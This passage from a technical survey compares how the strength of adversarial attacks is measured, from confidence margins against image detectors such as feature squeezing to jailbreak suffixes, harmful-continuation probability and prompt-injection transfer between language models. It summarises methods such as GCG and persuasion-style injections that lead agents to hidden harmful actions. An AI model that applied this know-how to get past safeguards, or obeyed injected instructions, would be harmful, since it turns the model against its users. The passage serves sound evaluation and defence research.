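Feature squeezing makes a coarser copy of an image by reducing the number of colours or smoothing neighbouring pixels, then runs the classifier on both versions. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the detector rejects the image. The method's designers reported detection accuracy of 98.8% on digits and 87.5% on small photographs in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017).

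In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) attacked a version of feature squeezing that combines several kinds of squeezing. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 images of each type, accepting any wrong answer, and raised κ in steps. The designers had tested it with κ = 10.

| Images | κ | Success against the detector | Average straight-line change | Average largest pixel change |
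|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| Digits | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 0.67 |
| Digits | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 0.75 |
| Digits | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| Photographs | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Photographs | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Photographs | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| Photographs | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.24 |

The designers tested beyond the minimum-confidence setting but still stopped too early. If they had tested digits only at κ = 10, they would have seen no successes.

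How much this matters depends on how far an attacker may alter an image. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) had already beaten one form of feature squeezing with attacks that produced similar outputs before and after squeezing. The designers replied in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) that this attacker could change any pixel by any amount. When they capped the change at 0.3 of a pixel's range, targeted attacks never succeeded and untargeted ones succeeded 1% of the time. Sharma and Chen's digit attacks on average exceed that cap at every κ. Their attacks on photographs are harder to dismiss, since they succeeded 78% of the time when the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.07.

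### Why confident errors escape detection

Feature squeezing flags inputs whose answers change easily, such as barely misclassified ones. In the earlier two-class example, each unit of movement changes the margin by 5. If squeezing undoes half a unit of the attacker's movement, the margin falls by 2.5 wherever the input lies, but the effect on the probabilities depends on the starting margin.

| Margin before squeezing | Wrong class's probability before | Wrong class's probability after | Difference |
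|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 18% | 55 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 92.4% | 7 points |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.945% | 0.05 points |

A threshold of 20 points would catch the attack at a margin of 1 and miss the other two. Blurring and other small disturbances work the same way.

Other detectors measure how far an input lies from typical examples of each class, usually in the network's internal representations rather than in the image. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) describes this design as common to many detectors. The score for a class falls with distance from its examples, and the detector rejects an input that scores low for every class. An input that has just crossed a decision boundary may lie in the sparse region between two classes. Pushing it further can place it among the normal examples of the wrong class.

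Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, found this pattern in their own detector and a simpler predecessor. They used maximum-confidence attacks designed to avoid rejection. As the attack budget grew from zero, both detectors at first rejected more inputs. At larger budgets, the network's internal representations of attacked inputs became indistinguishable from those of training examples, and both detectors missed the attacks. A test limited to small budgets would have covered only the range where detection was improving.

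Some detectors, however, miss even inputs near the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that flags images in sparsely populated regions of the network's last hidden layer. For 80% of the small photographs, the closest attack they found lay in a denser region than the original image, so it evaded the detector without any extra confidence.

### Attacking until the defence fails

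These failures led researchers to recommend raising the strength of an attack until the defence breaks. With no limit on changes, an attacker can simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so accuracy on the original label must eventually reach zero. If it levels off above zero, the attack is at fault. Athalye and colleagues list this among five warning signs that a defence is hiding useful gradients. The others are:

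- single-step attacks beat iterated ones on the model under attack;
- attacks made without access to the model beat attacks made with full access;
- random search finds errors that gradient-based search misses;
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The LID detector's designers had tested it with an attack built to evade it, which never succeeded even with no limit on the size of the change. Athalye and colleagues traced this to the search, which adjusted an image's distances to its current nearest neighbours when the best solution might involve different ones. They examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference, including LID, and judged that seven relied on unusable gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. Many of these failures, like distillation's, came from poor search rather than low confidence. One defence converts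 each pixel's brightness into a row of on-off values, which leaves no gradient. Its designers' attack left accuracy at 50%, while an attack using a smooth approximation of the conversion cut it to 0% with the same limit on the size of the change.

Reaching zero doesn't prove that an attack is good, since swapping in a picture of a dog reaches zero without finding any of the smaller changes that would also work. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make a related objection in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Some defences that add random noise hide their gradients in ways the five warning signs don't capture, yet researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was genuine. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case.

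The useful result is how much an attacker must change an image before the defence fails. Sotgiu and colleagues argue that a defence is robust enough if the changes needed to break it are so large that they alter what the image shows. They also ask whether a new defence takes larger changes to break than its rivals do.

### What minimum-distance attacks do well

Minimum-distance attacks are good at finding the smallest change that defeats a defence. When an attack can defeat every defence, we can compare defences by the size of the change it needs rather than by its success rate. On images of digits, Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of 2.05 to fool an unprotected network. Teaching the network to recognise attacks as an extra class raised this to 2.26, randomly switching off parts of the network raised it to 3.68, and the density-based detector raised it to 3.81. The last two force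 the attacker to make substantially larger changes, even though neither stops the attack.

Minimum-distance attacks can also produce the whole security evaluation curve in a single run, while a fixed-budget attack normally has to run again at every budget. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks on nine networks and found that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently came closest to the best known results. The first three look for the smallest change and APGD works within a fixed budget, so neither approach is inherently weaker.

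Minimum-distance attacks are misleading when the evaluator measures only the distance to the classifier's boundary but an attacker must also get past a detector. If the evaluator can include the detector in the search, the smallest successful change shows how far the attacker must go to get past both. Otherwise, the attack needs extra margin to allow for what the evaluator doesn't know.

| Question | Attack that answers it |
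|---|---|
| How little must an attacker with full knowledge change? | Minimum-distance attack on the whole system, including any detector |
| What share of inputs can that attacker flip within a limit? | Either kind, if the search is good |
| How wrong can the attacker make the model within that limit? | Maximum-confidence attack |
| Will an attack built without knowledge of the defence get past it? | Attacks at several levels of confidence, tried on the defended system |

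No single κ is enough to answer the last question. Sharma and Chen's success rate on photographs was still rising between κ = 50 and κ = 70, while detection of digits in Lu and colleagues' tests was lowest at κ = 30 and recovered at κ = 40.

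## What does confidence mean for an attack on a language model?

For an image classifier, the confidence of an attack is the gap between the wrong class's logit and the next-highest logit. A chatbot produces a logit for every possible next token, and a reply may run to hundreds of tokens, so it has no pair of scores for "harmful reply" and "harmless reply". Researchers have used several substitutes for this gap, and which of two attacks counts as stronger can depend on the substitute.

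### Why the classifier's margin doesn't carry over

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on attacks became harder to define, solve and evaluate when it moved from classifiers to language models. One reason is that harm has no formal definition, so studies have to rely on a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. Many language-model judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. Attackers can also fool judges, and a defence that filters replies in much the same way as the judge will score well even if both miss the same harmful replies. Replacing the judge therefore moves the decision boundary between successful and failed attacks, even when the model stays the same.

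"The smallest change that succeeds" also has no clear meaning for an attack on a language model, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between prompts. Researchers limit changes to images because a large enough change alters the right answer. But a chatbot should withhold certain help however the prompt is worded, so the attacker doesn't need to stay close to the original wording. Rando and colleagues note that researchers almost always let attackers type anything they like.

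Text is also discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel very slightly but can only change a token by replacing it, so gradients are a poor guide. Rando and colleagues write that people working by hand still find stronger attacks than automated searches do. A failed search is therefore even weaker evidence of a wide margin for a language model than for an image classifier.

Because language models sample their replies, a prompt has some chance of producing a harmful reply each time someone sends it, rather than lying on one side of a decision boundary as an image does.

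Rando and colleagues also discuss a more favourable view, that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could still set artificial limits, such as a prefix of fixed length or a few edits to a sentence. Rando and colleagues recommend well-defined sub-problems of this kind for scientific work, because without them nobody can tell whether defences are improving.

### The gap between refusing and complying

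The closest copy of the classifier's margin uses only the first token of the reply. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, list tokens that typically open a refusal, $R$, and tokens that typically open a compliant reply, $A$. After the model has read a harmful request, they compare the highest logit in each list:

$$\Delta = \max_{r \in R} Z_r - \max_{a \in A} Z_a .$$

When the gap $\Delta$ is positive, the model favors refusing. Li and Liu count an attack as successful when $\Delta \le 0$, which corresponds to κ = 0. An attacker who wanted more confidence could require $-\Delta \ge \kappa$ with κ > 0, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does for images.

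Li and Liu compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants, on 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Median gap before | Median gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 14.8 |

Training widened the gap on at least 97.5% of requests for every model. The trained models opened with a token from the refusal list on 92% to 99% of requests, so a refusal usually shows in the first token. The size of the gap depends on how each model splits text into tokens and on which tokens are in the lists, and Li and Liu advise against comparing it across models that differ in these ways. The figures therefore don't show that Gemma is ten times as hard to attack as Qwen. The confidence parameter κ had the same weakness when researchers compared source classifiers.

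Attacks that closed more of the gap also succeeded more often. Li and Liu call this an internal consistency check because they designed their own attack to close the gap. Random suffixes (strings added to the end of a request) and simple affirmative suffixes are better evidence, because they followed the same pattern although nobody had optimised them to close the gap.

Still, a compliant opening doesn't guarantee a harmful reply. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a Gemma model that raised the chance of the desired opening above 60%, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly.

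### When a lower loss isn't a stronger attack

Many automated attacks target a whole opening sentence instead of a single token. The best known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adjusts a suffix to make the model likely to begin its response with a fixed affirmative sentence. Its loss is the negative logarithm of that sentence's probability. With Carlini and Wagner's formula, a lower loss means a more confident attack, and one might expect the same of GCG.

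*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) found that a suffix's loss doesn't reliably predict whether it will work. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, suffixes with a lower loss were more likely to work, but some with a very low loss failed and many with a higher loss succeeded. GCG normally keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss, which worked on 20% of 30 requests. Trying every suffix produced during the search raised this to 77%. Much of the increase may come from making many thousands of attempts instead of one, so it doesn't measure how poorly loss predicts success. But it does show that the search had discarded suffixes that worked on requests where its final choice failed.

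Liao and Sun trace the failures to the first token. The loss scores each later token as if all the earlier ones had already appeared, so a target sentence can have a low total loss even though the model is unlikely to start it. In an actual reply, the model opens with a refusal and keeps refusing.

| | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 5% | 60% |
| Probability of each later token, given the ones before it | 99% | 70% |
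| Total loss | 3.09 | 3.72 |

GCG would rank suffix A above suffix B because A is more likely to produce the exact target sentence. But only 5% of replies to A start the way the attacker wants, compared with 60% of replies to B. After that start, the replies to B tend to vary in wording.

In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) sampled 50 suffixes at every 25th step of a GCG run and also found that the most successful suffix wasn't the one with the lowest loss. They give the same explanation, and their own attack puts more weight on the early tokens. Liao and Sun had tried that too, but many low-loss suffixes still failed. The first token is probably not the whole explanation, and in Geisler and colleagues' example only the opening of the reply went as planned.

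### The probability of a harmful continuation

A more direct measure is the total probability of all the harmful texts that the model might write in response to a prompt $x$:

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \,:\, \text{judge finds } y \text{ harmful}} p(y \mid x) .$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, because the number of possible texts multiplies with every token. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, estimate it for the beginning of a reply with a method they call Bounded Continuation Analysis:

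1. Compute the model's probability for every possible next token.
2. Keep the most likely tokens, stopping once they cover 99% of the probability or there are two of them.
3. Repeat this from each token kept, to a depth of eight tokens. The result is a tree with at most $2^8 = 256$ continuations.
4. Have a judge, here another language model, label each continuation harmful or harmless.
5. Multiply the probabilities along each harmful path and add up the results.

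Suppose, for example, that a tree is only two tokens deep. The model starts with a refusing token 70% of the time and a complying one 25% of the time, and the analysis drops the remaining 5%. After the refusing token, the model goes on refusing with probability 90% and turns to harmful help with probability 6%. After the complying token, it continues harmfully with probability 80% and harmlessly with probability 15%. The harmful probability is

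$$0.70 \times 0.06 + 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.242 .$$

The harmless paths add up to 0.668, which leaves 0.09 in branches that the analysis dropped. If all of those were harmful, the total harmful probability would be about 0.33. So the method gives a lower limit, which could be too low by at most the dropped probability. A test using greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would produce only the refusal.

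Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to 100 harmful requests, sent plainly and then wrapped in each of 18 known jailbreak templates. For the templates, the table gives the highest harmful probability any of them produced.

| Model | Greedy ASR, no attack | Harmful probability, no attack | ASR, 18 templates | Harmful probability, 18 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
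| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

Without an attack, all four models have a greedy ASR of zero, but Mistral's harmful probability is about 100 times Llama's. Under the templates, ASR reaches its maximum for Mistral and the two Qwen models. Mistral's harmful probability is then the lowest of the three, although it was the highest without an attack.

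Greedy ASR is a weak baseline, however. An evaluator who sampled a few replies to each request would probably have noticed Mistral's 21% as well. The ASR under templates is also bound to be high, because it counts a request as broken if any template ever drew a harmful reply. The average share of harmful replies would have approached 100% more slowly.

To check the method, the researchers sampled 100 full replies to each of 30 of the requests under each template and had a different judge score them. The rank correlation between the harmful probability and the share of harmful replies ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across the four models, where 1 would mean that both put the prompts in the same order. Using the template with the highest harmful probability for each request gave a success rate 2.6 to 7.4 times that of a randomly chosen template.

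Kapoor and colleagues' measure did badly at picking a single best prompt from an automated search. On a DeepSeek model, the search found a working jailbreak in 73% of runs, but the prompt with the highest harmful probability worked in only 32%. The measure shares some of the first-token gap's weakness because both look at how a reply begins, and eight tokens are enough for a model to start complying but seldom enough to contain anything useful.

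### Average score and best score

Sampling complete replies avoids this problem and needs no access to the model's logits. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, whose main subject is transfer, send each prompt ten times. A judge scores each reply $r_j$ from 0, for a refusal or an irrelevant answer, to 1, for full help with the harmful request. Jailbreak strength is the mean of the scores and jailbreak success is the highest:

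$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{score}(r_j), \qquad \text{success} = \max_j \, \text{score}(r_j), \qquad m = 10 .$$

Two invented prompts can have the same success and very different strength.

| Prompt | Scores of ten replies | Success | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

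An evaluation that keeps only the best score rates prompts A and B the same. If an attacker sends each of them once more, the model will probably refuse A and give substantial help in response to B.

The mean combines how often an attack works with how much help it gets. Ten mediocre replies that score 0.4 have the same mean as four perfect replies and six refusals, although the attacker would surely prefer the latter. Geisler and colleagues show when the mean can be read as a probability. Suppose the judge is calibrated, so that of all the replies it scores at 0.3, 30% really are harmful. Averaging over the model's possible replies then gives

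$$\sum_y P(\text{harmful} \mid y, x) \, p(y \mid x) = P(\text{harmful} \mid x) ,$$

which is the chance that the prompt produces a harmful reply. The judge that Angell and colleagues used rates how helpful and harmful a reply is, which is not quite the same thing, so their strength is better read as the average amount of harmful help.

Geisler and colleagues also used the average score of the model's own replies as a target for attacks. They kept GCG's search but replaced the fixed affirmative opening with this score. The change roughly doubled the ASR on Llama 3 8B. It also raised the ASR from 2% to 50% against a version protected by circuit breakers, a defence that works on the model's internal representations. A tester who relied on the affirmative opening would have thought this defence nearly unbreakable. As with defensive distillation, the original test failed because it used a poor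 formula.

Ten replies give only a rough estimate of how often a prompt works. A prompt that works 10% of the time will fail all ten times in about 35% of tests. The best score, unlike the mean, tends to rise as the evaluator samples more replies, so best scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of samples.

### Breadth across requests

"Strong" can also mean that an attack works on many different requests. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 GCG suffixes for a small Gemma 2 model, each optimised for a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. All the suffixes came from the same method with the same settings, so an evaluator who made only one could easily get an unrepresentative result.

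The share of requests a suffix works on also depends heavily on the model. In a smaller comparison, suffixes made for a single request worked on an average of 2% of requests for Llama 3.1, 11% for Gemma 2 and 35% for Qwen2.5.

The researchers then looked for the difference inside the model, measuring how far the suffix, rather than the harmful request, determines what the attention layers pass to the last position before the reply begins. Suffixes that dominated this position more strongly tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in one of the later layers. The relationship persisted when they considered only attempts that ended in refusal. The measure is therefore somewhat like a margin, because it can distinguish a nearly useless suffix from a promising one when both have failed. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves many exceptions, and the measure applies only to suffix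 attacks on models whose internals the evaluator can inspect.

### Which measure comes closest to κ?

| Measure | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First-token logit gap | The model's logits | The reply may turn harmless after a compliant start |
| Probability of a harmful continuation | Token probabilities and a judge | Covers only the first few tokens in practice |
| Jailbreak strength | Repeated sampling and a judge | Rough with few samples; mixes frequency and severity |
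| Breadth across requests | Many requests and a judge | Doesn't show how reliably an attack works on any one request |

The probability of a harmful reply matches κ better than the first-token gap does, even though the gap and κ are both differences between logits. κ matters because it measures the lead in the decision that the attacker wants to change, and for a jailbreak that decision is whether the whole reply is harmful. Jailbreak strength is the practical way to estimate that probability. Breadth measures something else, because κ describes an attack on one input.

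The match becomes exact for a classifier with two classes. If $p$ is the softmax probability of the wrong class, the margin equals the log-odds:

$$m = \ln \frac{p}{1 - p} .$$

The same formula turns the probability of a harmful reply into a margin. A prompt that works half the time has a margin of 0, one that works 80% of the time has a margin of 1.4, and one that works 99% of the time has a margin of 4.6. This margin doesn't depend on the scale of a model's logits, so it can be compared across models if the judge and the sampling settings are the same. But high margins take many samples to measure, because a prompt that works 99% of the time and one that works 99.9% of the time will both usually succeed ten times out of ten.

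The analogy with classifiers fails when the margin is negative. An attack on a classifier never succeeds with a negative margin, but a prompt that works 10% of the time has a margin of −2.2 under this formula and will eventually succeed if the attacker keeps sending it. The first success in a series of attempts may therefore come from a prompt weaker than a minimum-confidence attack, which at least reaches the boundary.

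κ doesn't measure severity either. Once a classifier chooses the wrong class, a larger margin doesn't make the label any more wrong. But two harmful replies from a language model can differ greatly in how much they help the attacker, so a prompt that reliably produces vague answers may be less dangerous than one that occasionally produces a detailed answer.

### What takes the place of the perturbation budget?

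Image attacks must change the image more to reach higher confidence. Geisler and colleagues note that an attack on a language model doesn't strictly need any limit on the prompt, because the judge's score already defines the attacker's goal. Any limit has to come from the attacker's resources or from what a defender's filters let through.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose limiting how unnatural a prompt may be and recording how much computation the attack took. They measure unnaturalness by perplexity, which is high when a text contains unlikely sequences. They calculate it from how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large collection of text. A prompt is over the limit if the perplexity of any stretch of eight tokens exceeds a threshold, which is set so that 99.9% of normal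 text passes.

After the researchers adapted each attack to this limit, GCG's average ASR over ten models fell only from 28% to 24%, and that of an attack based on random search fell from 89% to 82%. Li and Liu report a much larger effect from a different perplexity filter, which cut the success of a set of eight GCG suffixes from 65% to 1%. But they didn't adapt GCG to the filter, and their own more natural-sounding suffixes were almost unaffected, at 76%. So a limit on perplexity rules out some styles of attack but does little to limit how strong an attack can be. An image budget is different, because an attacker with a budget of zero can't change the image at all, whereas a perfectly fluent prompt can still be a jailbreak.

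Effort is a better candidate for the budget, as in the early spam research, which penalized the spammer for every alteration. Kapoor and colleagues measure effort in queries, and report the highest harmful probability among all prompts tried within $q$ queries as a function of $q$. The result resembles a security evaluation curve, with queries in place of distance, and both depend on how good the attacker's search is.

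## Do stronger attacks on language models transfer better?

An attack that is stronger on one language model is generally more likely to work on a similar model. This rule is less reliable than for image classifiers, because some attacks that always break their source model have no effect on others. Transfer also depends on how hard the source model is to break, which is easy to confuse with the attack's strength.

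### Predicting success from strength

Angell and colleagues ran the most direct test. They applied 33 published jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. On each of 20 open models, they measured a prompt's strength as its average judge score over ten replies. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights.

Any of the 20 models can be the source and any of the other 19 the target, which gives 380 pairs. For each pair, the researchers used a statistic called the AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts success on the target. A prompt succeeds if at least one of the target's ten replies scores 0.5 or more. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. It is 0.5 if strength predicts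 nothing and 1 if strength separates successes from failures perfectly.

Suppose prompts with source strengths of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 succeed on the target, while prompts with strengths of 0.5 and 0.1 fail. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure. The success is stronger in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The researchers also measured how similar the models are. They gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its internal representation of each one, a long list of numbers taken about four-fifths of the way through the network. For each instruction, they found its 100 nearest neighbours, the other instructions with the closest representations. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. If two models share 50 of every 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

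An attack's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model better when the two models were more similar. Prediction was also good, as measured by AUROC, for some dissimilar pairs, but no very similar pair had a low AUROC. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that strength helps predict transfer, but not that making an attack stronger would make it transfer better. Nobody built these prompts against a particular source model, so the source only screened ready-made attacks. A prompt may do well on both models because its method is good in general, or because both models have weak safeguards against that particular request. The test used only average scores, so it doesn't show whether a simple record of success on the source would have predicted transfer nearly as well. The researchers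 also chose the layer for measuring similarity because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the result look stronger than it is.

### Making the source more like the target

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity can be engineered by training three source models to imitate their targets, a procedure called distillation. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights imitated a Llama model with 8 billion, a 3-billion Llama imitated the 7-billion Qwen, and a 14-billion Qwen imitated a 27-billion Gemma. Each source learned from its target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and from 5,120 of its own refusals, so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. The training used none of the target's replies to harmful requests.

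After distillation, similarity between the Gemma and Qwen models rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the neighbours they shared rose from about 44 to about 59 of every 100. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. The researchers then took the prompts whose strength on the source model exceeded a threshold and averaged their best scores on the target model. This average was higher after distillation for every pair and at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

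For the ready-made prompts, this must reflect a change in which prompts counted as strong on the source, because the prompts and the target stayed the same. Imitating the target made the source a better guide to which prompts would work. A further test did change the attacks. The researchers optimised new suffixes against each source before and after distillation, and those made on the distilled version transferred better at every threshold.

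The experiment therefore shows that imitating a target makes attacks transfer better from the source, but it is less clear that the rise in similarity is the reason. Imitation also changes other things, such as the style of the source's answers. The gains in transfer also didn't closely follow the gains in similarity, most of which came early in training. A source trained on a third model's answers would have been a useful comparison. The experiment also used only three pairs, each trained once with one set of settings.

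### Attacks that broke robust models

Several larger collections of attacks come from tests of agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to send emails or edit files. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as a web page, to turn the agent against its user. A jailbreak seeks help that the model should refuse, so results from prompt injections may not carry over exactly to jailbreaks.

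*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action without mentioning that action in its final message to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks once on each model that could process them.

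| Model that the attacks first broke | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Qwen3 VL was the most vulnerable to transferred attacks, 53% of which succeeded against it, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had done worse in the competition itself. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks work only on vulnerable models.

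An earlier competition, held in March and April 2025, showed the same pattern in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports that attacks on the more robust models transferred better, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. It proposes transferability as a proxy for an attack's strength, which may be useful for ranking attacks but would make "stronger attacks transfer better" true by definition.

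*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on copies of six popular websites. The benchmark combined 18 everyday tasks with 35 injected messages and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked a planted button or link. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

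The pattern also appears in suffix attacks on chat models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports that suffixes optimised on a small Llama 3.2 model transferred better to a less strictly trained Qwen model than suffixes optimised on the Qwen model transferred to the Llama model.

### A strong attack or a robust source?

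None of this shows that attacks transfer better because they are stronger on the source model. An attack can barely succeed on a model that is hard to break, or succeed by a wide margin on one that is easy to break. Suppose every attack had a single level of power, every model had a single level of resistance, and an attack succeeded when its power exceeded the model's resistance. The attack's margin on a model would be its power minus that model's resistance.

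| | Attack made on an easy model | Attack made on a hard model |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the attack | 7 | 8.1 |
| Resistance of the source | 2 | 8 |
| Margin on the source | 5 | 0.1 |
| Margin on a target with resistance 7.5 | −0.5 (fails) | 0.6 (succeeds) |

In these invented figures, a minimum-confidence attack on the hard model transfers, while a high-confidence attack on the easy model doesn't. The margin on the source model still matters when two attacks share a source, because the attack with the larger margin has more power. When the sources differ, the attack with the larger margin can have less power.

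In the competition, attacks on robust models transferred much better than attacks on less robust models, but the reruns suggest that they weren't noticeably stronger against their source models. Stronger attacks should have worked more reliably when the organisers sent them to the same model again. The attacks on the robust Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, about as often as attacks on the less robust models did.

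Real attacks don't fit neatly on a single scale of strength. Attacks that broke GPT-5 or Grok 4 almost never broke Opus 4.5. In TRAP, the most effective kind of persuasion varied by model. GPT-5 was most vulnerable to messages that claimed other people had already complied or that appealed to consistency, while DeepSeek-R1 was most vulnerable to messages that claimed authority.

### How selection produces the asymmetry

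In TRAP, every model faced the same 630 attacks, so nobody made an attack "on" GPT-5 and then moved it elsewhere. Transfer from model A to model B is simply the share of A's successful attacks that also succeed on B:

$$T(A \to B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} .$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of attacks that work on A, and $|A \cap B|$ is the number that work on both A and B. GPT-5 was vulnerable to 80 attacks and DeepSeek-R1 to 273, and the published percentages imply that 71 attacks worked on both. Transfer from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 is therefore 71/80, or 89%, and transfer in the reverse direction is 71/273, or 26%. The numerator is the same in both rates, so they differ only because more attacks worked on DeepSeek-R1.

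The same arithmetic ranks all six models.

| Model | Successful attacks out of 630 | Ordinary tasks completed | Average transfer to the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 89% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 22% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 83% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 61% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 61% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 67% | 39.1% |

The fewer attacks succeeded against a model, the better those attacks transferred to other models. Llama 4 Maverick ranks second, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have resisted many attacks because it wasn't capable enough to carry them out. A source model can produce attacks that transfer well without being well defended, as long as it rarely fails and the attacks it fails on also work on other models.

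The models clearly share weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1 fell for 43% of all the attacks but 89% of those that worked on GPT-5, about twice as many as chance would give. GPT-5 fell for 13% of all the attacks and 26% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, which is also double. However, this increase over chance is the same in both directions for any two models.

Part of the overlap comes from the situations in which the attacks appear rather than their wording. Of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, 77 used a button rather than a link. When Korgul and colleagues tested both forms on the same email task, buttons worked 46% to 66% of the time and links 6% to 9%, depending on the model. So the attacks that worked on GPT-5 mostly used conditions in which most agents are vulnerable.

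The strict arithmetic doesn't apply to the competition by Dziemian and colleagues, because participants wrote different attacks for different models, but a similar selection effect remains. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If those 13 scenarios are easy for attackers in general, the Opus attacks would transfer well for that reason alone. Comparing attacks written for different models within the same scenario would help separate the strength of the attacks from the ease of the scenarios.

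The organisers acknowledge that participants could also try a strategy on one model and adapt it for another. If someone refined an idea on several weaker models before getting it to work on Opus 4.5, the resulting Opus attack would already be known to work on other models.

The sample is also small. With 44 attacks, each run once per target, a measured rate of 44% is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 58%. The uncertainty is probably larger, because participants reused their own templates. One person produced 63 nearly identical attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Even so, the measured rates of 44–81% are so far above those for attacks from other sources that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

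### Optimised text that stays in the family

People wrote the attacks in the competitions, but automated attacks on text can be much more specific to the model they were developed on. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr used GCG, the token-by-token search, to optimise strings placed before and after an injected instruction. They optimised some strings for a single task and others for a set of tasks. They did this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested the strings on seven other models.

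| Target | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
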